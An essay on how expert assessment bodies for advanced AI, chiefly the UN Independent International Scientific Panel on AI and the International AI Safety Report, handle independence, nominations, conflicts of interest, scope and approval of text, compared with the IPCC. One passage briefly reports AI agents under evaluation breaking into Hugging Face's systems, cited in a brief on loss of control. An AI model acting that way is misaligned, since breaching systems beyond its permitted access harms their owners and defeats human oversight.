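# The independence of expert assessment bodies for advanced AI from governments and secretariats

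## How expert assessments of AI are made and who takes part

An assessment body is a group of experts whom governments ask to read the existing research on a subject, judge how strong it is and summarise it for policymakers. Its members don't run new experiments or make policy. Climate science has had such a body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), since 1988. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now has two prominent ones. The first is the group of researchers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report, a series the United Kingdom first commissioned after a summit in 2023. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel), which consists of forty experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel.

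Both bodies deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its Preliminary Report that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading systems, and that most countries lack the technical expertise to assess them. A government without that expertise can rely on what the companies tell it, what a better-equipped government tells it, or a shared assessment. The shared assessment is worth having only if its writers do not answer to the companies or the other government.

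### Negotiators, regulators and governmental experts

In a negotiation, delegates speak for their states, whatever their own views, and the text is whatever the states will accept. The UN Panel was created this way. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on its terms of reference, and The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the process as arduous. When the General Assembly adopted the terms, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and Denmark's delegate spoke for the European Union, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

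Unlike a regulator, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power to write or enforce rules, and it commits in its *FAQ* not to set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

Groups of governmental experts are harder to distinguish from assessment bodies, since their members may know the subject just as well. The UN has used the format for questions such as security in cyberspace. States send the members, who defend their states' positions, and the group issues a report only if everyone consents. Such a report is useful evidence of what governments will accept, but weaker evidence of what the research supports, because a member may block a sentence she knows to be true. Members of the UN Panel, by contrast, serve in their personal capacity and take no instructions from a government or an employer.

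### The stages of an assessment

An assessment starts with a mandate, in which an authority decides that the work should happen and what it should cover. For the International AI Safety Report, thirty nations agreed on the idea and the British government commissioned Bengio to carry it out. The UN Panel's mandate is General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly asked for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. It wanted the assessments in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", with thematic briefs where the Panel thinks them necessary.

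The findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A finding is policy-relevant if it bears on a decision that governments face, and prescriptive if it is a recommendation about which decision to take. So the Panel may write that safeguards are falling behind capabilities, but not that states should therefore license developers. The distinction is less clear in practice. The Panel writes in the executive summary of its Preliminary Report that realising AI's opportunities safely requires "dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access", which a finance minister could fairly take as advice.

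Negotiators seem to have settled early on the wording about prescription. It was already in a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), which asked only for "scientific assessments". By the draft of 24 June (United Nations, 2025), negotiators had changed that request to "evidence-based scientific assessments" and added a requirement of balanced geographic representation. The wording about prescription went into the final resolution unchanged.

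The next steps are nomination, when somebody puts names forward, and appointment, when somebody chooses among them. In the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau, the small group of scientists whom member governments elect to lead the work, selects them. For the UN Panel, the Secretary-General drew up a list of forty from more than 2,600 applicants to an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. The members then elected their own two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, with room for up to three vice-chairs.

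Scoping is the choice of questions. Governments take part in scoping at the IPCC and at its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before he joined the Council. The UN Panel has more freedom to choose its questions because the Assembly named a very broad subject and let the members pick the topics of their briefs. Bengio's team narrowed its subject to three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them.

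The experts are formally responsible for drafting. They often split into working groups by topic, and the UN Panel may consult outside experts informally. A secretariat of permanent or seconded staff arranges meetings, keeps the timetable and sometimes helps with the text. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, and the staff list in the Preliminary Report includes three people from the United Nations University under "Editing and Drafting Support".

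During review, people other than the writers comment on the draft. At the IPCC, these include governments as well as scientists. For the first full International AI Safety Report, the secretariat gathered comments from civil society and industry, and the chair and writers decided what to do with them, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UN Panel had much less time. It reports holding a three-day plenary meeting and more than 60 virtual meetings within three months to produce its Preliminary Report. It presents the text as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so much of the outside scrutiny comes after publication.

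The bodies differ most in who approves the final wording. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments approves the summary line by line, but the UN Panel's findings need no approval from the UN or its member states. Publication is usually timed for a political meeting. Bengio's team has presented its reports at international AI summits. The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum of governments, companies, researchers and civic groups that the Assembly set up in the same resolution that created the Panel.

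These choices lengthen the assessment process. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three, and he credits the long cycles with allowing extensive review of drafts. The UN Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released a report on 1 July. A report on AI that took six years would be mostly out of date, so some loss of scrutiny looks unavoidable. It is less clear how much scrutiny the UN Panel must give up, partly because nobody wrote down the procedure at the start. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so, according to Oweke, they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES decide rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and approval. The resolution on the UN Panel requires disclosure of conflicts of interest but does not specify how members should settle a disputed sentence.

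### Kinds of document

The full report presents the evidence with its references. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report has fewer than sixty pages, covers seven domains from AI science to child safety, and lists 386 references.

A summary for policymakers condenses a full report for officials who won't read all of it. In the IPCC and IPBES, the term refers specifically to a summary that governments approve. An executive summary may look the same, but it is the experts' own short version. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote an executive summary for its *Preliminary Report*. On the report's web page, the Panel offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so many officials may read only the summary. Governments that want control over an assessment therefore have reason to concentrate on the summary.

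A thematic brief is published between annual reports and covers a single issue. It is quicker to produce than an annual report but, Oweke notes, undergoes less scientific scrutiny. The UN Panel issued its first brief as an "advance unedited version".

A position paper argues for a course of action or an institutional stance, and neither AI body has a mandate to write one. Individual members still hold positions and voice them alongside the official text. In its announcement of the Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". That may well be right, but it is Ressa's judgement, and the layout of a press release does little to prevent readers from mistaking it for a finding of forty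 experts.

### From Bletchley to the UN Panel

The two AI bodies grew out of separate efforts that began within weeks of each other. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months, with 39 experts from 33 countries (UN ODET, *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*). Its members served in their personal capacity, like those of the later Panel, but had a different job. Guterres wanted advice on what institutions the world should build, so the group could and did make recommendations.

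In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the participating nations agreed on an "international, independent, and inclusive" report about frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. As host, the United Kingdom commissioned Bengio to lead the report and housed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute. His team published an interim version on 17 May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. An Expert Advisory Panel oversaw the work, with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full report, the work of 100 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

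The second full report followed in February 2026. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* reported these categories from a launch event at Daystar University in Kenya. The British government had promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home.

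The UN advisory body finished its work in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report containing seven recommendations, including the creation of a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue. Member states wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The open call for panel candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October, and the appointments followed in February 2026.

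States still had some ways to communicate with the Panel after that. The Assembly may hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views. It held a briefing on 19 June 2026, and UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) provides an unofficial record. The Preliminary Report appeared twelve days later. The co-chairs also had an audience at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. ODET counts more than 3,000 participants there, with 163 countries represented.

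The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It used an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to examine how people might lose control of AI agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the result. As of 1 October, ODET's page showed no second brief. The next annual report, which the Panel describes as its first comprehensive one, is due for the Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Later that year the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference. The members will therefore be writing the report for governments that can change their mandate.

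Three questions about these bodies are still in dispute. The first is whether experts who are not bound by a national position can agree on anything about advanced AI that a government could use. The second is how governments should set up such a body, from how members are nominated to who has the final say over the text, if they want its judgement to be independent. The third is whether a report that secretariat staff help to draft is still the work of the experts who sign it.

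## What it means for an expert to be independent of a government

When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN Panel on 12 February 2026, the delegate of Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and fifteen other states, called the Panel's independence essential to its legitimacy. The British delegate made the same point, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. But during negotiations the year before, states had disagreed about what independence required. Developing countries wanted governments to have limited influence over the Panel, with some guidance on how it was run and a larger part in nominating its experts. The countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Both sides could still say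 that they favoured an independent panel, because "independent" can mean at least five different things.

### Five things the word can mean

An expert is free from instructions when no government or employer may tell her what to conclude. Her selection is independent when the governments that will read the report cannot choose her for the views she is likely to express. A group of experts controls its agenda when it decides which questions to answer, and it controls its text when nobody outside the group can change or block a sentence. The experts are materially independent when their salaries, grants and promotions do not depend on anyone with a stake in the findings.

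A body can have any of these without the others. Suppose a ministry employs a scientist and never tells her what to write. She is free from instructions, but she knows the ministry decides on her promotion, so she may leave out an unwelcome finding without being asked. Scientists who write the chapters of an IPCC report answer to no government for what they write there, but governments approve the summary line by line.

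A scientific panel supports the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Union (2025) wants the panel's experts to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. But under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. By contrast, the UN Panel's founding resolution gives nobody outside the Panel a right to approve its procedures, but several of the Panel's members work for AI companies.

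Anyone can read in a resolution who appoints an expert body's members, and a published rule can settle who approves its text. A ban on instructions to members is the hardest protection to verify, because outsiders cannot observe a phone call from a ministry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies mainly on this ban when it explains its scientific independence in the Preliminary Report.

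### Impartiality, expertise and geographical balance

An expert whom nobody controls may still be biased. For example, she may overestimate a danger she has studied for twenty years. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They find that the report covers frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more fully than the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They say they do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want an account of how the Panel chose and ranked its topics, so that readers can judge whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who was on the Panel. Independence removes only some causes of bias, and a government employee can still weigh evidence fairly.

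Expertise is separate from independence. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns national academies, which nominate people to its study panels, that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its writers are. In AI the two aims also conflict, because many of the people who know the most capable systems best work for the companies that build them. A rule that excludes those companies therefore also excludes some of the knowledge.

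Geographical balance gives a panel a range of experience. A researcher from a country whose languages AI systems handle badly will notice things that others miss. Balance is easily confused with independence because the same resolutions call for both, but a body can have one without the other. The UN General Assembly represents every member state, and all its delegates act on instructions from their governments.

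The UN Panel is very well balanced by nationality. Its forty members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. But according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, nine members listed under other nationalities hold posts at American universities or technology companies, among them an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon and a Senegalese and a Latvian at Princeton. Eleven of the forty are therefore either American or hold posts at American institutions. An expert who works abroad is probably harder for her own government to pressure, but easier for the government of the country where she works.

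### From 2,600 candidates to forty members

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* allowed anyone with the right expertise to apply for the UN Panel, except employees of the UN system. The selection criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the culture and science agency UNESCO, and ODET. The Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to appoint everyone on Guterres's list for terms ending on 11 February 2029.

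No single government could put a person on the Panel by this route, but governments could nominate candidates. The resolution required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States", and the UN General Assembly did not define how much consideration was due. At least one nominee was appointed, since Ukraine's delegate complained at the appointment meeting about "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation". The UN's page of biographies does not show which other members were nominated by governments. This information would be easy to add, and it would help readers judge the independence of the selection more than the number of applicants does.

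The resolution allows the Panel no more than two members of the same nationality, no more than two with the same affiliation, and no employees of the UN system. Princeton and ETH Zurich both reached the limit on affiliation. Only UN employment disqualifies a candidate outright, so a minister's adviser or a company's research director may sit on the Panel, but a researcher at UNESCO may not. Oweke's account of the negotiations explains the exclusion. Governments had watched UN agencies compete for money and mandates on AI, and they wanted to keep the agencies from controlling the Panel. But they left the screening of candidates to three UN bodies with interests in AI policy, so the review that Guterres called "independent" was independent of individual governments but hardly of the UN itself.

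The Assembly voted on the forty names as a single list, so a state could not remove just one candidate. Ukraine disliked one and abstained on the whole list. Voting this way protects individual experts from hostile governments, but it also means that nobody outside the Secretary-General's process assessed any candidate individually.

The first draft of the resolution would have given the Secretary-General more power. It split the Panel into an expert committee and an advisory committee and let the Secretary-General appoint the expert committee's two chairs (quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's response to the negotiators, ICC 2025). In the final version, the members elect their own co-chairs.

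### What the members promised

The members of the UN Panel are experts on mission, the UN's term for people who carry out a task for the organisation without joining its staff. The UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (ST/SGB/2002/9, 2002) set the rules for them. Each expert signs a declaration promising not to seek or accept instructions about their duties "from any Government or other source external to the Organization", and to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view".

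The last four words of the first promise limit it to instructions from outside the UN. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI omits this limit when it paraphrases the pledge as a ban on instructions "from any Government or other source". An expert who took direction from a UN official would not break this promise, though she might well violate the Panel's founding principles of independence and scientific rigour. The duty of loyalty to the UN is also an odd one for a scientist. An accurate report will usually serve the UN's interest, but it would not if, for example, the evidence showed that a UN forum was doing no good.

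Experts also may not accept honours, gifts or pay from a government or anyone else for their UN work, although a government that invites them to an event may cover travel and lodging at roughly UN rates. They may not pass unpublished information to a government without permission, even after they leave. According to the official commentary, the Secretary-General or the appointing authority can admonish an expert or end her assignment. The appointing authority for the UN Panel is the General Assembly, so in principle the member states, which have promised not to interfere with the experts, could together dismiss them.

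The pledge binds the expert but not her government. If an official calls her with a request, she has a written reason to refuse, which may be useful if she wants to. But she can still comply without anyone noticing.

### Experts whom governments nominate

The governments and international organisations with a seat on the *International AI Safety Report*'s Expert Advisory Panel nominated its members, according to the first full report (2025). In its July 2025 list for the report, the British government calls the members "nominated representatives" and expects them to promote the findings in their own countries.

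That list names 28 national nominees, with two seats still empty. About half worked in a ministry or government agency. Kenya nominated a deputy director from its information ministry, Türkiye the head of foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated academics, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony.

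Three of the nominees were chief science advisers: Mona Nemer for Canada, Chris Johnson from the British science ministry and Gill Jolly from New Zealand's business ministry. Their independence is hard to classify. A chief science adviser's job is to tell ministers what the evidence shows, even when it is unwelcome, and a good one may never have been told what to conclude. But these advisers' governments chose them, first for the job and then for the panel, and pay them. They were therefore not independently selected and are materially dependent on their governments, even if their judgement is entirely their own.

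Whether this is a problem depends on how much control she has over the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that its advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the chair and the writers have the final say. With that limit, her closeness to government is mostly an advantage, because she can warn the writers which sentence a minister will misread. If she could veto sentences, it would be a reason to distrust the report. When independent writers control the text, their advisers' dependence on governments matters much less.

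An expert's independence depends on the role as much as on the person. India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, where he counts as India's representative. He also sits on the UN Panel, in his personal capacity and under the pledge. His knowledge and employer are the same in both roles, but he speaks for India only on the advisory panel. Other governments can therefore infer something about India from his agreement there, but only his own opinion from his agreement on the UN Panel.

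The United States had a nominee on the list of July 2025 but is not among the countries that the 2026 report lists as having nominated members. A government that nominates can presumably also stop nominating. The UN Panel is less exposed to this. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, sit on it, although the United States voted against the panel's appointment.

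### A member with ties to a state

Ukraine's objection at the appointment meeting concerned material dependence. Its delegate said that the Russian member kept close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", which raised a possible conflict of interest. The only Russian on the Panel is Andrei Neznamov, whom the UN's biography describes as managing director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank. That is a senior post, but he does not run the bank. He also chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission.

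Ukraine's delegate had his own reasons to object, since his country has been at war with Russia for years, but the objection may still be right. It is hard to turn into a rule, though. Barring experts who hold posts in national AI bodies would also exclude Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Barring state employees would exclude Qinghua Lu, who works for Australia's national science agency, and probably most of the Panel's professors at public universities. In the Russian case, people fear that the state would punish an employee for an unwelcome finding, and that risk varies between countries far more than formal ties do. A rule that sorted states by how they treat dissenting scientists would make sense, but the General Assembly would not pass it.

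Recusal is a more modest remedy, and the 2002 regulations already contain a version of it. An expert on mission may not help manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if she or the business could profit from her UN position. If she has such a conflict, she must give up the interest or recuse herself from the matter. The Preliminary Report mentions Sberbank's AI model, GigaChat, alongside models from Europe, India and elsewhere, as a regional contribution to open AI. A survey of such models could reasonably include it. But Neznamov works at Sberbank, and readers have no way to find out whether he contributed to that passage.

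### Four members at technology companies

Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies. Oweke notes that four of the forty members nevertheless have their main jobs at big US technology companies. He does not name them, but four of the UN's biographies fit. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce. They sit as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian members, so the limit on nationality does not affect them. The limit on affiliation would have allowed a second member from each company.

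CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported Guterres as saying that all members would serve "independent of any government, company or institution". These four can serve without taking instructions from any of them, but they aren't financially independent, because a company pays their salaries. Panel membership is unpaid, so every member needs another source of income. The 2002 regulations allow experts on mission to keep other jobs that are compatible with their duties.

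An expert's ties to companies can also affect their independence from governments. The United States and China both treat their leading AI companies as national assets, so a finding that embarrasses one of these companies may also displease its government.

The available protection is disclosure, but it is limited. The resolution requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest" when they are nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. It doesn't provide for anyone else to see the declarations. Under the 2002 regulations, experts file financial statements only if the Secretary-General asks for them, and the statements remain confidential. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the Preliminary Report. They note that this is not evidence of capture, meaning that companies or donors control the result. Dignum was a member of the UN advisory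 body that recommended creating the Panel, and the article discloses this.

Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they handle experts' declarations of interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN Panel follow the European Medicines Agency's approach and also have a committee that can require members to step aside.

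This seems right, and it sacrifices less expertise than the European Union's rule. For example, the Preliminary Report's passage on open-source AI says Meta's "powerful" Llama models helped open models spread, but it also warns that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is public. A Meta lobbyist probably wouldn't have written that warning. A published declaration and a note on who drafted the passage would let readers judge its impartiality for themselves, and the Panel would keep a member who knows how a large AI company works.

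### Who decides what the experts may look at

Governments can also influence an assessment before it begins, by deciding what it covers. The UN Panel's limit to non-military AI grew stricter during negotiations on the General Assembly resolution. In the second revision of the draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, dated 24 June 2025, the resolution itself "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final resolution kept those words.

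The Preliminary Report leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, as one would expect, but it also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside the mandate to the extent that the military domain is involved. An AI system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen would give an army laboratory the same help. The Panel can assess the terrorist's use but not the laboratory's, which is an odd limit if the aim is to find out how dangerous the system is.

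Excluding military AI takes away part of the Panel's control over its agenda, but does so fairly honestly. The limit is public and repeated in the report, so readers know what is missing. Pressure to soften a finding would be worse, because readers would never learn of it. Still, states with military AI programmes have made sure that this Panel will not assess them, and a busy official may mistake a report on some AI risks for a report on all of them.

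The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says, among its next steps, that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution lets states offer views but gives them no power to set the Panel tasks, so the members appear to have offered more than their mandate requires. The offer can be read generously as ordinary service, since governments help choose the IPCC's questions and an assessment that answers questions no government has asked is likely to go unread.

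The pledge doesn't settle how far states may take up the offer. A request from one government comes from outside the UN, and the members may not treat it as an instruction. The General Assembly is part of the UN, so a task from the Assembly arguably falls outside the ban. The practical danger is that states' questions will crowd out those the members would have chosen, because forty unpaid people who meet mostly online can write only so many briefs. The offer is compatible with independence if the Panel decides whether to take on a state's question, how to frame it and what to answer. It is unclear from the sentence in the report whether the Panel may refuse.

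Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether the Panel sets its own agenda at all. In July the Panel gave examples of subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and the governance of AI, but its first brief covered the Hugging Face break-in. The members appear to have chosen that subject in response to events, which is one hopeful sign, although the Panel has not published how it chose.

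### How people behave when their own state has a stake

Experts who are required to serve as individuals may still favor their home states. Testing for this would require many decisions by such experts, a record of how each one voted, and a way to tell when a home state had something to gain. Assessment bodies rarely provide any of this because they publish joint texts. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, provides all three. Its judges have a duty to be impartial and do not represent their home countries.

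Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, studied the 56 cases up to then in which the judges had voted on a question of substance. They compared the judges' votes with one another because lawyers seldom agree on the correct legal answer against which votes could be checked. If the judges are unbiased, a judge from one country should be no more likely to vote for that country than a colleague from elsewhere. But judges voted for their own state 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a party with which they had no relationship.

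A judge's bias towards their own state may do little harm on a bench of fifteen. If both parties have a judge there, the two biased votes cancel out and about thirteen others decide the case. Posner and de Figueiredo therefore also looked at disputes in which a judge's own state took no part. They found that judges favoured states with similar wealth and political systems to their own, but the evidence for loyalty to regional groups or military allies was weak. Earlier researchers had found no lasting alignments of this sort, but Posner and de Figueiredo reply that those studies did not control statistically for other factors. In the published version, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), they claim strong evidence only that judges favour their own state and states of similar wealth.

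None of this shows that governments gave the judges instructions. A judge may vote for her own state because she hopes it will back her for another term, because she already shared her government's outlook when it nominated her, or because she trained in the same legal tradition as its lawyers and finds their arguments natural. The votes would look the same in each case, and a pledge to refuse instructions doesn't address any of these causes.

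Some features of the court make it a poor guide to scientific panels. States propose the judges, and the General Assembly and the Security Council elect them for renewable terms of nine years, so a judge who wants to stay has reason to please governments. Members of the UN Panel applied for their own seats and serve for three years, and the resolution doesn't specify whether they can serve a second term. A case before the court also has a named winner and loser, which most findings about AI do not. Brazil and Finland, for example, don't have opposing interests in whether safety tests predict how a model behaves after release. The large home-state effect should therefore appear, if it appears at all, in the few passages that mention a particular country or its companies, such as a comparison of American and Chinese models, and recusal would help with those passages.

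A scientific panel could be more vulnerable than the court to a single partisan member. Judges decide by majority, so one partisan vote is usually harmless. The UN Panel works by broad consensus, so a determined member may get a sentence softened by continuing to object.

The preference for states of similar wealth probably carries over better to AI assessment, because it doesn't depend on a dispute between two states. Experts from rich countries may see an AI system mainly as something that could go wrong, while experts from poor countries may see the same system as something their hospitals can't get. Both groups can think this way without instructions from a government, and no declaration of interests would reveal it. Geographical balance does little for independence, but it protects much better against this kind of bias, because people who start from different places are more likely to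 notice each other's assumptions.

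## Who has the last word on the text

Even when experts take no instructions, government delegates may be able to strike out what they write. Governments have this power over the IPCC's summaries. Experts settle the wording of the ozone treaty's assessments and the two AI bodies' reports, and a single expert has the final say on the International AI Safety Report.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

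The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and the ways to limit it. Each group writes a long report in chapters and a short summary for policymakers. A synthesis report then combines the three groups' findings.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how governments approve a summary. When the chapters are complete, the authors send governments a draft summary, and they revise it after governments comment in writing. Delegates and authors then meet for several days, and sometimes nights, to go through the draft one sentence at a time. Delegates object or ask for additions, and the scientists who lead the working group explain the sentence or propose new wording. The meeting moves on once no government objects, which can take hours for a single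 conclusion. The March 2014 session on climate impacts in Yokohama ended nearly a day late, according to *IPCC* (Chiew, 2014), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group.

The authors also have a veto, because the summary must be consistent with the chapters. They can refuse to add a claim that the chapters contradict, however many governments support it. But they cannot keep a sentence in the summary over a delegate's objection, even if the chapters fully support it. They can explain or rephrase the sentence, but it stays out unless the delegate agrees. A government can therefore keep a true finding out of the summary much more easily than it can add a false one.

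Governments only "accept" the chapters, without discussing them line by line. Acceptance means agreeing that the chapters present a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. One reason for this approach is that a working group's report can run to well over a thousand pages, and delegates who need a week for thirty pages would need most of a year for the whole report. Acceptance also leaves control of the science with the people who wrote it. In its description of author roles, the IPCC (2024) makes lead authors responsible for a chapter's final text.

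As an exception, authors may still change a chapter after acceptance to bring it into line with the approved summary, provided that they list the changes in writing. A qualification that a delegate gets into the summary during the plenary can therefore be added to the chapter it summarizes. For the synthesis report, governments approve the summary line by line and adopt the longer text section by section, under the procedures of the IPCC (2018).

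Acceptance by governments does not verify a report's facts. A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish within decades, and governments accepted it along with the rest. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists the error among the embarrassments that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

IPBES, the biodiversity body, copied most of this. Its member governments also approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters, but they do both in a single plenary, whereas an IPCC summary goes first to a session of the working group and then to the full Panel. IPBES has a standing group of 25 experts, five from each UN region, to oversee the science. Governments elect them, so the scientific oversight is not separate from governments either.

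### What governments do to a draft

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the published versions of eight IPCC summaries, four from the 2007 assessment and four from the 2013–2014 assessment. All eight were longer when published, by between 17 and 53 percent.

For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also classified each of the 886 changes by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 changes before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it. The earlier changes mostly made the text clearer or more rigorous. In the plenary, changes to make the text more relevant to policy rose from 6 to 15 percent of the purposes recorded, and changes of emphasis or balance rose from 12 to 17 percent. Delegates often asked for more examples, which the authors could usually supply.

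The study is the best evidence available on how approval changes a text, but it probably makes the process look gentler than it is. Christopher Field, one of its four authors, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, and the team relied on its own familiarity with the changes to classify them. A label such as "balance" can also describe either a fair correction or a concession to an oil exporter. Governments had some influence on the 598 earlier changes too, since the summary's authors were answering their written comments. The comparison begins with the draft that governments received, so if an author left out a finding because she knew which delegation would object, the finding is missing from both versions and does not count as a change.

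Authors anticipate objections but don't always retreat. In September 2013 delegates met to approve the summary on physical science, which included what became known as the carbon budget. This is the idea that warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide humans have emitted, so any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the report. Critics of one figure complained that it ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. The authors had heard rumours of trouble and had prepared support for each sentence of the chapter. Delegates approved this part of the summary last.

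Three large states disliked the finding but could not get it removed. The text on it grew from 145 words to 275 by Mach and colleagues' count. The extra words may have been useful explanation or padding to make the point less sharp, and it is impossible to tell which from a word count.

### The figures that disappeared in 2014

The summary on limiting climate change fared worse, losing three whole figures and ten panels from others during approval, all showing greenhouse gas emissions by region or by countries' income. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Later that year, when governments approved the synthesis report, they deleted a box on Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits countries to preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

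The income figures were sensitive because the 1992 convention lists the developed countries by name and gives them heavier duties than the rest. A chart that sorts countries by present income puts some fast-growing economies, most notably China, in a separate group and shows how steeply that group's emissions have risen. Negotiators could expect their opponents to use the chart in arguments over who should cut emissions, although it doesn't address that question. The next year's summit in Paris was supposed to produce a new agreement on it.

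Researchers who helped write the mitigation report disagreed in the journal *Science* about what to learn from this. Navroz Dubash and colleagues wanted scientists and governments to work more closely on such material, and opposed insulating the summary from politics. Mach and colleagues agree. This view has considerable merit, because no grouping of countries follows from the data alone, and scientists who notice a chart's political meaning beforehand may find another chart that informs readers just as well.

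But it is hard to see how closer work would have saved these figures. The emissions were real, the income groups were standard, and some governments objected to what the combination showed. If scientists must find a presentation to which nobody objects, a government that keeps objecting can rule out every presentation that makes the point. The data remained in the chapters of the full report, but a minister's adviser who read only the summary would not have known to look there.

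Governments can also treat the same material differently from one session to another. The draft summary on impacts also had a box on Article 2, which governments approved after long discussion and which grew by a third. Mach and colleagues think that how the scientists chairing a session run it has a lot to do with such outcomes. It is a little worrying that the content of a scientific summary may depend on this.

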